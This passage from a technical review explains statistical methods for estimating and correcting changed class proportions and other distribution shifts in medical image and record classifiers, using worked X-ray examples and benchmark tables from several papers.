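The calculation assumes label shift, and the interval does not include uncertainty about that assumption. If the extra flags came from a new scanner and the true prevalence is still 10%, the hospital gets the same interval of 23% to 37%, and a larger batch would narrow it around the wrong value. The interval also assumes that patients are independent. Ziegler and Czyż warn that outbreaks violate this assumption, since people who catch a disease from one another tend to arrive together. Ignoring these clusters usually makes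 the interval too narrow.

### Pairs of class and attribute

The label shift assumption can fail when the proportions of something other than the class change. Suppose men's and women's X-rays differ, and most ill patients are men in the source data but women in the new batch. The distribution of X-rays among ill patients then changes, even though it stays the same among ill men and among ill women.

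Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, deal with this by making the latent variable a pair: the class y and a nuisance attribute z, such as sex. They assume that p(x|y, z) stays fixed while the proportions of all the pairs may change. This is ordinary label shift with a longer list of classes, so EM applies unchanged. They call the method test-time label-shift adaptation (TTLSA):

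1. Train a classifier on source data to predict the pair, and calibrate it.
2. Run EM on the unlabelled batch to estimate the proportion of each pair.
3. Reweight each input's probabilities accordingly, and add up the pairs that share a class.

The attribute needs to be recorded only in the source data, not in deployment. In step 1, the researchers also adjust the training to treat every pair of disease and attribute as equally common. Otherwise, a network can learn to recognize the attribute instead of the disease.

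The first test of TTLSA used coloured digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and in training the colour predicted the answer 95% of the time. The 21 test distributions ranged from complete correlation between colour and digit, through none, to complete correlation in the opposite direction. An ordinary classifier got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while classifiers trained to ignore colour performed about equally well on all the distributions. TTLSA matched them when colour and digit were unrelated and did better everywhere else, because it could relearn what the colour implied from each batch of unlabelled test images. The batches held 64 or 512 images, and with the larger ones TTLSA came close to the performance of a version that received the true proportions.

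The second test used CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The class was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the attribute was sex. The researchers varied the link between the two in the same way and found essentially the same pattern. Sex was easier to predict from the images than effusion, with a simple classifier reaching an AUROC of 0.973 for sex and 0.861 for effusion. The researchers attribute this partly to breasts being visible in frontal scans.

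In both tests the researchers created the shift by changing the proportions of the pairs, so their assumption held by construction. Four standard benchmarks gave a less favourable result. The table compares average accuracy with that of an ordinary classifier, and the second column shows how the share of the most common pair changed:

| Benchmark (class; attribute) | Most common pair, source to deployment | Ordinary classifier | TTLSA |
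|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (blond hair; sex) | 44% to 49% | 95.93% | 95.55% |
| Waterbirds (bird type; background) | 73% to 39% | 93.19% | 95.23% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence implies another; negation words) | 49% to 49% | 82.70% | 82.60% |
| CivilComments (toxicity; mention of a minority group) | 55% to 65% | 88.00% | 85.03% |

TTLSA performed best only on Waterbirds, where the proportions changed most. On CivilComments it lost three points. Sun and colleagues explain that ordinary training favours the most common pair, which happened to become even more common there.

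The method is unlikely to help when the inputs change for reasons other than the class and the chosen attribute. Adding attributes makes it more plausible that the class and attributes account for the change, but it also multiplies the number of class-attribute pairs and the labelled data needed for them. Rules in some settings may also forbid a diagnosis that depends on the patient's sex, even where it improves accuracy.

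### What happens when label shift fails

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) compared six methods for estimating the share of positive reviews in batches of 500 Amazon reviews of books and electronics. The comparison covered several kinds of simulated shift. Every method used a logistic regression classifier trained on 5,000 reviews.

Three of the methods were covered earlier: counting predictions, correcting the count as in BBSE, and EM. Another averages the classifier's probabilities, which is the first round of EM, and a variant corrects that average as BBSE corrects a count. The last, DyS, searches for the mixture of the two classes' source scores whose histogram best matches the batch's.

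The table gives the average error in percentage points, combining the results for shifts in both directions. In the last three columns, half of the training reviews were positive.

| Method | Positive share changes by 50 points, nothing else changes | Trained on one product category, tested on the other | Category mix changes by 50 points, positive share by 25 | Category changes completely, positive share by 25 points |
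|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions | 16.7 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 13.0 |
| Corrected count | 8.8 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| Average probability | 16.1 | 6.0 | 11.1 | 15.4 |
| Corrected average | 3.9 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 11.8 |
| DyS | 2.9 | 14.9 | 2.8 | 14.1 |
| EM | 2.7 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 14.5 |

EM was the best method under pure label shift and the worst when only the product category changed. In the second case, it treated the unfamiliar vocabulary as a change in opinion and moved its estimate away from the true proportion, which was still 50%. Averaging the probabilities, which makes no such adjustment, was the most accurate method there.

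González and colleagues favour methods designed for label shift, such as EM, when category and proportions change together. Their figures support this for a moderate change of category, where EM was off by only 2.5 points. But after a complete change of category, every method was off by at least 11 points on average, and EM was no better than counting.

A further test added or removed positive reviews from one category only, which changed the make-up of the positive class as well as its size. All the methods that correct for label shift got worse. Counting and plain averaging improved, but only because two of their errors happened to partly cancel. These are simulations with two classes, one kind of text and one simple classifier, so the exact figures may not carry over to images. But the reversal in the ranking has a clear cause and should occur elsewhere too.

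Small departures from label shift do less harm. Ziegler and Czyż simulated five classes and let the classifier's accuracy within each class differ between source and deployment. They judged the typical error of BBSE and similar methods tolerable up to a difference of about five points. A difference of that size matters more when a class is rare. If the prevalence stayed at 10% but the X-ray classifier's specificity fell from 90% to 85%, the flag rate would be 21.5% and the corrected estimate would be 16%.

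Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, gives a mathematical account of how much contamination the likelihood method tolerates. Suppose a fraction λ of the batch comes from some unrelated source, such as scans of the wrong body part. With exact class probabilities, the squared error of the estimated proportions is, with high probability, at most a constant times

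λ + (k log(n/k) + ξ) / n,

where n is now the size of the batch, k is the number of classes and ξ sets the level of confidence. The error is the total over the classes, and it concerns the proportions among the uncontaminated cases. The bound holds whatever the contaminating inputs look like.

For two classes and 500 patients, k log(n/k)/n is about 0.022. A few stray scans, well under 2% of the batch, therefore hardly affect the guarantee. The guarantee is of little use if an unknown disease accounts for 16% of the batch, or if a new scanner makes a fifth of the patients look ill when they are healthy. The result also leaves the constant unspecified, so it does not give a margin of error for a particular hospital.

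If the classifier's probabilities are inexact, the bound gains another term, in which Lecestre multiplies the classifier's average error by the largest ratio of deployment to source proportions. That ratio is 3 in the X-ray case. A classifier that is adequate for a small shift can therefore be inadequate for a large one.

### Signs of misuse

An impossible estimate is the clearest warning that the label shift assumption may not hold. If the X-ray classifier flagged only 6% of 500 patients, the correction would give a prevalence of −6%. Under label shift, the flag rate can fall below the false-positive rate of 10% only by chance, and 6% is three standard errors below it. Software that replaces negative estimates with zero hides this evidence, so the analyst should check the raw value.

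A very small gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates is another warning that the corrected count may be wrong, because the correction divides by that gap. The gap can be checked before any deployment data arrive. González and colleagues examined the 100 worst errors of the corrected count and found that the gap was under 0.05 in 46 of them. The worst errors occurred when only 2% of the training examples belonged to one class, which left too few to measure that class's error rate.

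An analyst who measures a classifier's error rates on its training data will correct too little, because a classifier usually does better on the examples it learned from. If the X-ray classifier had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% on its training data, an analyst using those figures would get an apparent prevalence of 16% for a batch with no shift.

EM can go wrong in a similar way, because the proportions p(y) in its formula must be those for which the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. If the developers trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the classifier would give a flagged patient an 89% probability of being ill and an unflagged patient 18%. If an analyst then based p(y) on the hospital's usual prevalence of 10%, EM would converge on an estimate that all patients are ill.

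Testing the procedure on labelled source data not used for training or calibration can catch most of these errors. The analyst hides the labels, runs the whole procedure and checks that it returns the known 10%. The test is worth repeating after randomly discarding healthy patients until 30% of the sample is ill, because some miscalibrated classifiers give the right answer only when the class proportions have not changed. The test cannot detect errors caused by a new scanner, however, because all its images came from the old one.

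## Telling changed class proportions from changed inputs

The estimators in the previous section assume label shift, and even the best of them gave poor estimates on reviews of an unfamiliar product category. An analyst therefore needs to tell whether the class proportions, the inputs, or both have changed. Roschewitz and colleagues propose a procedure for medical images that needs no deployment labels. It estimates the new class proportions, resamples the source data to match them, and tests whether the resampled data still differ from the deployment data.

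The method classifies a shift as prevalence shift, covariate shift or mixed shift. The paper uses "covariate shift" for any change in what the images look like, which is broader than the definition q(y|x) = p(y|x). A scanner that makes healthy lungs look diseased would count, although it changes the probability of illness given the image. The paper also mistakenly gives the condition for prevalence shift as q(y|x) = p(y|x), but the method requires q(x|y) = p(x|y).

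### Testing outputs and testing features

The procedure uses two tests. One compares the probabilities that the classifier gives to source and deployment images, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class. This test finds the cut-off at which the share of images with a lower probability for that class differs most between the two sets. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance.

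In the X-ray example, suppose the prevalence rises from 10% to 30%. The largest gap is then about 14 points, at a score of 1.06, halfway between the two peaks, where 78% of source patients and 64% of deployment patients score lower. With 1,000 source and 500 deployment patients, chance produces a gap of more than 7 points only 5% of the time, so the test should easily detect the change. With only 100 deployment patients, that 5% threshold rises to 14 points, and the test would often miss the change.

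The other test compares features. An encoder turns each image into a vector, which the researchers reduce to the 32 directions that account for most of the variation. They then measure the similarity of two vectors z and z′ as exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ), where σ is the median distance between vectors. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for very different ones. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

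average similarity within the source + average similarity within the batch − 2 × average similarity between source and batch.

If both sets of vectors come from the same distribution, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them is close to zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the analyst pools the vectors, randomly splits them into two sets of the original sizes, recalculates the MMD, and repeats the split many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original one. When several images belong to one patient, the analyst should keep them together in each split, because treating related images as independent causes false alarms.

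The two tests detected different kinds of shift. On chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportions of men and women, which is no better than chance because its false alarm rate was about the same. On mammograms from 250 examinations, the output test detected 25% of scanner changes, while the feature test detected at least 80% with every trained encoder. But the feature test detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts, averaged over the data sets. A pneumonia classifier's outputs depend strongly on how many patients are ill and hardly at all on their sex, whereas an image's features reflect many things besides the disease.

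Detection also depends on the choice of encoder. The classifier's own network can serve as the encoder, but its training tends to make it keep what helps with the diagnosis and discard the rest. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, did better. With 250 images they detected 85% of the changes in the sex ratio on average, and with 1,000 they detected all of them. Two encoders trained with labels missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% in one chest X-ray collection, even with large batches. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs was sometimes better than one trained on medical images, so a hospital may not need to train its own.

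### The identification procedure

Roschewitz and colleagues combine the tests as follows:

1. Compare the source data with the batch using both tests. With k classes there are k + 1 p-values, so each has to fall below 5%/(k + 1) to count as significant, which limits the overall rate of false alarms. If none does, stop and report no shift.
2. Estimate the class proportions in the batch. The researchers use a method called class probability matching, which assumes label shift, as EM and BBSE do.
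3. Resample the source data so that its classes have the estimated proportions.
4. Repeat the feature test, and the output test if necessary, and read off the verdict from the table below.

| Features differ after resampling? | Outputs differed before? | Outputs differ after resampling? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Not tested | Prevalence shift |
| Yes | Yes | No | Mixed shift |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Covariate shift |
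| Yes | No | Either | Covariate shift |

Anyone implementing step 2 from the paper should note that it defines the class ratio as p(y)/q(y), whereas its later formulas need q(y)/p(y).

The evaluation covered detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, grading breast density in mammograms and detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. For each combination of shift type, shift strength and batch size, the researchers drew 200 batches and counted how often the verdict was right.

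| Actual shift | Data | Images in the batch | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Average over data sets | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | Average over data sets | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or site | Average over data sets | 500 (mammograms: 250 examinations) | 89% |
| Sex ratio and prevalence | RSNA chest X-rays | 1,000 | 97% |
| Sex ratio and prevalence | PadChest chest X-rays | 1,000 | 75% |
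| Scanner and prevalence | PadChest chest X-rays | 1,000 | 77% |
| Scanner and prevalence | EMBED mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |
| Site and prevalence | Retinal photographs | 1,000 | 100% |

With batches of 1,000 images, the method correctly identified mixed shifts 85% of the time on average. On PadChest, it still misidentified about a quarter of them at that batch size, which could lead a hospital to choose the wrong remedy.

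These rates come from favourable conditions, because the researchers made every shift by resampling existing collections. A prevalence shift made this way satisfies q(x|y) = p(x|y) by construction. For the scanner shifts, they varied the proportions of scanners already in the collections, so the results are only weak evidence of how the procedure would perform with an entirely new scanner. The procedure also gives the same result for a change of scanner and a change in the patient population. The researchers suggest using recorded information such as age, sex or scanner model to tell them apart.

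### How the verdict can be wrong

The main weakness is in step 2. The procedure uses an estimate that assumes label shift to decide whether label shift has occurred. If the difference disappears after resampling, new class proportions can explain the data, but something else may explain it equally well.

The scanner described earlier makes some healthy patients look exactly like ill ones, so the procedure resamples the source data to 30% ill, although the true prevalence is still 10%. If the scanner changes nothing else in the data, the resampled source data matches the target data, and the procedure wrongly reports a prevalence shift.

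Suppose the scanner also changes the grain of every image. The features still differ after resampling, so the procedure correctly detects that the images have changed. But the outputs differed before resampling and match afterwards, so the result is mixed shift with a prevalence of 30%. The same pattern would appear if the prevalence really had tripled and the new scanner had changed only the grain. Scanning people known to be healthy would again help distinguish the two cases.

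The opposite mistake is also possible. If a scanner distorts the scores so much that no mixture of the two source classes fits them, the outputs differ both before and after resampling. The method then reports only covariate shift, even if the prevalence has also changed.

When only the output test detects a shift, the procedure reports prevalence shift almost by default, because the feature test was not significant before resampling and probably won't be afterwards. Repeating the output test after resampling would be a useful safeguard. If the outputs still differ, the estimated change in proportions does not explain the difference.

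Resampling can also make a difference lose statistical significance by shrinking the sample. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 source patients, 100 of them ill, and raises the ill share to 30% by discarding healthy patients. That leaves 333 patients and raises the threshold for the output test from 7.4 points to 9.6. A gap of 8.5 points would be significant before resampling but not afterwards, even if the new proportions did not reduce it. To check, the analyst can shrink the original source sample to 333 patients without changing its proportions and see whether the gap is still significant.

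A difference that remains after resampling the source data does not prove that the images have changed, although Roschewitz and colleagues say it does. A badly calibrated classifier can give a wrong prevalence estimate, and the resampled data would then have the wrong class proportions.

### When labels and a few features move together

If both the class proportions and the inputs have changed, the analyst needs a model that allows both. Sparse joint shift, the intermediate assumption from *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, is one such model, suited to data such as the columns of a patient record. With x_I for the few features that move with the label and x_R for the rest, it requires

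q(x_R | x_I, y) = p(x_R | x_I, y).

The importance weight q(x, y)/p(x, y) then equals q(x_I, y)/p(x_I, y), because the factor for the remaining features cancels. The weight therefore depends only on the label and the shifted features x_I. If no features shift, the model reduces to label shift.

The paper illustrates this with records of COVID-19 tests. In the source data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. The researchers then simulated a variant that was more harmful to older people, raising the positive rate to 80% among them and 50% among the young. Since the age distribution stayed the same, the correct weights are easy to calculate:

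| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.80 / 0.40 = 2.00 | 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33 |
| Younger | 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 | 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 |

A label-shift method gives all positive cases the same weight. With equal numbers of older and younger people, the best single weight would be 0.65/0.40 = 1.63, which is too low for the older group and too high for the younger.

Comparing the features one at a time would also mislead an analyst here. The distribution of every recorded feature except age and gender changed, because those features depend on whether a person is infected. Yet age was the feature that had shifted along with the label.

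### What makes sparse joint shift identifiable

Two different features may each explain the same data. Suppose the hospital also has a blood test that is positive for 70% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, and that its errors are independent of the X-ray classifier's. In the batch, 11.5% of blood tests are positive. The blood tests alone imply a prevalence of (0.115 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 10%, while the X-ray flags imply 30%.

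One explanation is that the error rates of the X-ray flags have changed, perhaps because of a new scanner, and the prevalence is 10%. Another is that the error rates of the blood test have changed, perhaps because the laboratory changed its procedure, and the prevalence is 30%. If the scanner is the true cause and the errors remain independent, the second explanation still fits the joint frequencies of flags and blood tests exactly. A third indicator of the disease that is reliable in both data sets would show which explanation is correct, provided that the error rates have changed for at most one of the three indicators.

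The paper's theorem generalizes this. It requires that, when the features that actually shifted and any rival set of the permitted size are all held fixed, the distributions of the remaining features in the different classes are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. If this holds for every rival set, the unlabelled deployment inputs determine the joint distribution of features and labels.

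The condition limits how many features may change. If more than half may change, the true set of changed features and an alternative set can together include every feature, leaving nothing to distinguish the two explanations. The model is also a poor fit for raw images, because a new scanner changes almost every pixel.

### Fitting the model with SEES

SEES, the paper's algorithm, looks for weights w(x, y) that depend on only a few features and make the reweighted source inputs resemble the batch:

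Σ_y w(x, y) p(x, y) ≈ q(x).

SEES-d, the version for discrete features, tries each possible set of moved features in turn. If the analyst allows one feature to move, the algorithm takes a candidate such as age and fits a weight for every combination of age and label. The reweighted source data should match the batch's joint frequencies of age, one other feature and the classifier's prediction. The algorithm sums the squared errors over every choice of the other feature. Fitting the weights for a given candidate is a linear regression, and SEES-d reports the candidate with the smallest total error. Comparing only three variables at a time avoids comparing every combination of all the features, which grows exponentially with the number of features.

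For continuous features, SEES-c builds the weights from functions that the analyst chooses and penalizes the use of many features. It uses the classifier's probabilities in place of p(y|x), so miscalibration can affect it as it affects EM. The printed formula adds the penalty to a quantity that the algorithm maximizes, which would reward using more features, so an implementation should subtract the penalty.

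On the COVID-19 data, SEES-d correctly identified age as the shifted feature. The mean squared error of its weights was 0.002, against 0.144 for BBSE and 0.573 for KLIEP, which estimates importance weights under covariate shift. In simulations on three data sets, SEES became more accurate as the samples grew, while the errors of BBSE and KLIEP, which assume the wrong kind of shift here, hardly changed.

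The simulations satisfied sparse joint shift by construction. SEES often made larger errors when more features shifted, and it did slightly worse than BBSE under pure label shift. On real differences between US states and between years, SEES estimated changes in accuracy to within about two or three percentage points on average.

### When inputs and labels contribute separate factors

Factorizable joint shift does not limit the number of features that move. It assumes that the importance weight is a product of a function of the input and a function of the label:

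q(x, y)/p(x, y) = a(x) b(y).

In factorizable joint shift, the ratio of the test density to the training density is a product a(x)b(y), where a depends only on the features x and b only on the label y. This would happen if a hospital's patients were selected partly by how their X-rays look and partly by their diagnosis, with the two influences multiplying. The shift is a covariate shift if b is constant and a label shift if a is constant. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* explains that every factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

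The model is too flexible to determine the shift from unlabelled inputs. Adding up over the labels gives

q(x)/p(x) = a(x) Σ_y b(y) p(y|x).

An analyst can estimate the left-hand side from the data, but can then choose any positive values for b and set a(x) to make the equation hold. Every choice fits the inputs perfectly but gives different probabilities of illness, because q(y|x) is proportional to b(y) p(y|x).

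For the X-ray flags, only the ratio b(ill)/b(healthy) matters:

| b(ill) / b(healthy) | Prevalence | Chance that a flagged patient is ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 31% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 16% | 47% |
| 3.9 (label shift) | 30% | 77% |
| 10 | 42% | 90% |

All four rows reproduce the 31% flag rate. Knowing the prevalence from another source would remove the ambiguity, because with two classes there is only one solution once q(x) and q(y) are both known.

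Even this family excludes shifts that change the ratio between the odds of illness for flagged and unflagged patients. For example, a scanner that raises the flag rate only among healthy patients lowers that ratio from 36 to about 12.

The 2026 analysis extends the model to numerical labels, where another ambiguity appears. In one example, the only input is a yes-or-no feature whose frequency rises from about 16% to 40%. The paper assumes label shift and runs a version of EM from three starting points. All three runs reproduce the 40% almost exactly but end with visibly different label distributions, because two input categories contain too little information to determine the whole distribution.

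### The restriction in general conditional shift

Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, obtain a unique answer by restricting how the inputs may change within each class. They assume that

q(x|y)/p(x|y) = h(x),

with the same function h for every class. Since each q(x|y) is a probability distribution, h must average exactly 1 within every source class. Factorizable joint shift is looser because it allows the ratio to be h(x) times a different constant for each class. The restriction is equivalent to requiring b(y) = q(y)/p(y), a case that *Factorizable joint shift revisited* also studies.

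The class proportions and h are identifiable if, in addition, the source classes' input distributions are linearly independent and every class occurs in the batch.

EM shows why this works. Under label shift with class proportions π_y, the inputs would have distribution m(x) = Σ_y π_y p(x|y). If EM reaches a maximum where every class has a positive proportion, the ratio q(x)/m(x) averages 1 within each source class. This is the condition the model places on h, so h(x) = q(x)/m(x) satisfies the model. If the class distributions p(x|y) are linearly independent, only one set of proportions gives such a maximum.

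EM can therefore estimate the proportions correctly under some departures from label shift. The formula for the probability of illness also stays the same, because h cancels from its numerator and denominator. With only the X-ray flags, no such departure is possible, because the conditions 0.8h₁ + 0.2h₀ = 1 and 0.1h₁ + 0.9h₀ = 1 hold together only when h₁ = h₀ = 1, which is ordinary label shift. Inputs with more than two possible values allow other choices of h.

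One plausible case is a change in image grain. Suppose the classifier's score captures everything in the image that is relevant to the disease, and that the score follows label shift. If, among patients with the same score, the change in grain is unrelated to illness, then the ratio h depends only on the image and averages 1 in both classes. This also requires the new kind of grain to occur somewhere in the source data.

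A scanner that adds half a unit to every patient's score breaks the restriction. It multiplies each class's score density by the same function of x and by a constant that differs between ill and healthy patients. If the prevalence is still 10%, EM estimates it at about 27%. Factorizable joint shift includes this case, with b(ill)/b(healthy) = 0.35, but the unlabelled scores do not favour that value over any other.

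The analyst usually cannot detect this error from the data. Scores that would rule out label shift do not rule out general conditional shift, because h can vary to fit them. Without a further limit on h, the model can match any q(x) covered by the source data, except when EM drives one class's share to zero. Lang and Liu leave open how to test their assumption with labelled source data and unlabelled deployment data. For the same reason, such a test probably cannot work in most cases.

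In their simulated scenario that violates label shift, one class follows an exponential distribution and the other a normal distribution. They set the exponential's source mean to e^0.5 − 1, which makes the constants for the two classes agree. With a different mean, the same kind of change would break their assumption. Their method estimated the proportions more accurately than its competitors in this scenario, but it maximizes the same likelihood as EM. The improvement over EM must therefore come from estimating the source probabilities with a neural network instead of the nearest neighbours used in the competing version of EM.

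They also tried the method on the records of 2,149 patients, some with Alzheimer's disease, using the 1,529 non-smokers as source data and the 620 smokers as the deployment batch. A statistical test rejected label shift with a p-value of 0.02. Their estimate of the share of smokers with the disease had a relative error within 10%, while the competing estimates were off by at least 15%. To check their own assumption, they estimated q(x|y)/p(x|y) separately for patients with and without the disease and found that the two ratios were similar for most patients. This check needed the smokers' diagnoses, which would be missing in a real deployment.

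## Estimating changed proportions of hidden subgroups

General conditional shift allows the inputs within a class to change without specifying why. One common reason is that each class contains several kinds of patient, and their proportions have changed. TTLSA can correct for this when the source data include the relevant attribute, such as sex, but often the attribute was not recorded, and sometimes it is unknown.

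Under latent subgroup shift, the proportion of patients in each hidden subgroup u changes, q(u) ≠ p(u), but the distribution within each subgroup stays the same, q(x, y|u) = p(x, y|u). *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in income, which can affect both their medical records and their risk of disease.

Neither covariate shift nor label shift holds in general. The probability of illness given a record, p(y|x), and the distribution of records among the ill, p(x|y), are both averages over the groups, so both change with the group proportions. The change would be a covariate shift if income affected illness only through what is in the record, and a label shift if income affected the record only through illness.

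### Reweighting the groups

The probability of a label in the deployment batch is

q(y|x) = Σ_u q(y|x, u) q(u|x).

Nothing changes within a group, so q(y|x, u) = p(y|x, u). Bayes' rule gives q(u|x) = p(x|u) q(u) / q(x), and also p(x|u) = p(u|x) p(x) / p(u). The factor p(x)/q(x) is the same for every group and label, which leaves

q(y|x) ∝ Σ_u p(y|x, u) p(u|x) q(u)/p(u).

Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of the source patients and 90% of the deployment batch. The ratio q(u)/p(u) is then 9 for group 1 and 0.11 for group 0. Suppose also that 10% of source patients with a given record x belong to group 1, and that the probability of illness for this record is 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0. The source prediction is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Reweighting changes the group probabilities from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1, so the deployment prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

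Now take another record, x′, with the same illness rates in each group, but for which half the source patients belong to group 1. Suppose the overall share of ill patients rises from 26% to 74%, and the analyst who assumes label shift knows this exactly. The three assumptions give these probabilities of illness:

| Record | Source patients in group 1 | Covariate shift | Label shift | Subgroup shift |
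|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10% | 26% | 74% | 74% |
| x′ | 50% | 50% | 89% | 79% |

For x′, the label-shift answer of 89% is impossible if the groups are real, because even in group 1 only 80% of patients with this record are ill. For x, the label-shift answer happens to be right. This contradicts a claim in the paper's preprint that the error of a label-shift correction can be zero only when there is no shift. The published version gives the same error formula but omits that claim.

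If the source data record the group, estimating q(u)/p(u) is the label-shift problem again, with groups in place of classes:

q(x)/p(x) = Σ_u p(u|x) q(u)/p(u).

In the example, record x is equally common in the source and the batch, while x′ is 4.56 times as common in the batch. If w₁ and w₀ are the two ratios, then 0.1w₁ + 0.9w₀ = 1 and 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₀ = 4.56, which again gives w₁ = 9 and w₀ = 0.11. Real records are too varied to count one by one, so the analyst would instead use a classifier's predictions of the group, as in BBSE. The analyst can adapt to another batch by estimating q(u)/p(u) again, without retraining the model.

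### Finding groups that nobody recorded

When u is also missing from the source data, the method needs two more variables in that data. A proxy w is a noisy indicator of the group, such as the district where a patient lives, which partly indicates income. A concept c is a summary, such as a doctor's note on the presence and spread of an infection, and within a group the input affects the label only through c. From the deployment batch, the method needs only the inputs.

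The paper assumes the following causal graph:

- The group u affects everything else: the input x, the concept c, the label y and the proxy w.
- The input affects the concept, and the concept affects the label.
- There are no other arrows. In particular, x has no direct effect on y, and w neither affects nor depends on anything except u.

It follows that, within a group, the proxy is independent of the input, the concept and the label, and the label is independent of the input when the concept is also fixed.

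A small invented example shows why this is enough to find the groups. Take 1,000 source patients whose doctors noted an infection, and record whether each had a high temperature, which of two districts they lived in, and whether they were ill:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 390, of whom 294 ill | 160, of whom 56 ill |
| Normal temperature | 160, of whom 86 ill | 290, of whom 64 ill |

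Suppose these patients come from two hidden groups. Within each group, temperature, district and illness are unrelated, so the same share of the group's patients are ill in all four cells. If that share is 20% in one group, subtracting 20% of each cell's total patient count from its count of ill patients removes that group. The remainders are 216 and 24 in the top row and 54 and 6 in the bottom row. Both rows have the ratio 9 to 1, as they should if only one group is left, since temperature and district are unrelated within it. So 90% of the remaining group live in district A.

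The only other fraction that makes the two rows proportional is 80%. Subtracting it removes the other group and leaves a ratio of 1 to 4, so 20% of the group with the lower illness rate live in district A. We can therefore use the table to identify two groups, with illness rates of 80% and 20%, and how each is divided between the districts, without any record of who belongs to which group.

With more groups, the same search is an eigendecomposition, which finds the directions that a matrix only stretches and by how much. For a fixed concept and label, let A be the table of p(x, w|c) and B the table of p(x, w, y|c). Each group u contributes the same pattern to both tables, but its contribution to B is multiplied by p(y|c, u). The eigenvalues of A⁻¹B are therefore the rates p(y|c, u), and its eigenvectors give p(w|u).

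The rest follows in four steps:

1. Find the group probabilities for each input from p(w|x) = Σ_u p(w|u) p(u|x). If 27% of source patients with record x live in district A, then 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.27, and the share π in group 1 is 10%.
2. Solve for q(u)/p(u) by comparing how common the inputs are in the source and the batch, as above.
3. Find p(y|x, u) from the way illness varies with the proxy among source patients with the same input.
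4. Put the results into the adjustment formula.

The calculation finds a group with an 80% illness rate, but nothing in the data identifies that group as "low income", and swapping the two groups throughout would fit equally well. Swapping them doesn't change the predictions, because the formula sums over both groups and their order doesn't matter. An analyst can describe the shift by reporting that a group living mostly in district A has grown from 10% to 90% of patients, but needs outside knowledge to say who these patients are.

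The number of groups must be finite, and both the input and the proxy must take at least as many values as there are groups. Every group in the batch must occur in the source data. The groups must have different illness rates for the same concept, because otherwise the eigenvalues coincide and the eigenvectors are not unique. The analyst must also choose the number of groups, and the paper suggests using the number of proxy values if nothing better is known.

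### What breaks without a proxy or a concept

Without the districts, the table would show only temperature and illness, and many combinations of group sizes, temperatures and illness rates would reproduce it exactly. Without the concept, temperature could be related to illness within a group, so the group's ill patients could have a different mix of temperatures from the group as a whole, and no single subtraction would remove this difference.

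For the general case, the paper relies on results on the related problem of estimating causal effects when a common cause is hidden. Without a concept, the known methods require observing u for some patients, knowing the proxy's error rates, or placing a prior on those rates. Without a proxy, the effects are not identifiable in general. If both are missing, u itself must be observed. These results do not prove that every method for subgroup shift needs both variables, and the paper does not claim otherwise.

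Real proxies and concepts can easily violate the graph's assumptions. If polluted air in district A causes disease, the district affects illness directly and is not a valid proxy. If the doctor's note leaves out a blood result that matters for the diagnosis, part of the effect of x on y bypasses the concept.

The paper acknowledges that such assumptions are typically not testable, because nobody observes u. Some violations should still be detectable. The distribution p(w|u) does not depend on the concept, so repeating the calculation for patients without an infection should again put 90% of one group and 20% of the other in district A. A clear disagreement would be evidence against the model, but agreement would not prove it, because several violations could together leave these figures unchanged.

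### An autoencoder built around the graph

Tables of frequencies are impractical for images or long records, so the paper instead uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each example and a decoder reconstructs it. The encoder takes a source patient's input, concept, label and proxy and assigns the patient to one of a few categories, which represent the hidden subgroups.

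The graph determines which variables each part of the decoder may use. Two parts reconstruct the proxy and the input, each from the category alone. A third reconstructs the concept from the input and the category, and a fourth reconstructs the label from the concept and the category. Training minimizes the reconstruction errors plus a penalty for categories of very unequal size. The analyst then treats the assigned categories as if they were recorded groups, trains ordinary classifiers for p(u|x) and p(y|x, u), and applies the adjustment formula.

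The researchers tested this on simulated data with two hidden groups. They drew 10,000 examples per data set, and group 1 rose from 10% in the source to 90% in deployment. The proxy was fairly noisy:

| Method | AUROC in deployment | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.686 | 79.7% |
| Covariate-shift weighting | 0.327 | 92.0% |
| Label-shift weighting with the true class proportions | 0.685 | 82.9% |
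| BBSE | 0.679 | 58.8% |
| Autoencoder without the graph | 0.673 | 79.4% |
| Autoencoder with the graph | 0.813 | 89.2% |
| Adjustment formula with u recorded in the source | 0.917 | 93.2% |
| Trained on deployment labels | 0.919 | 93.4% |

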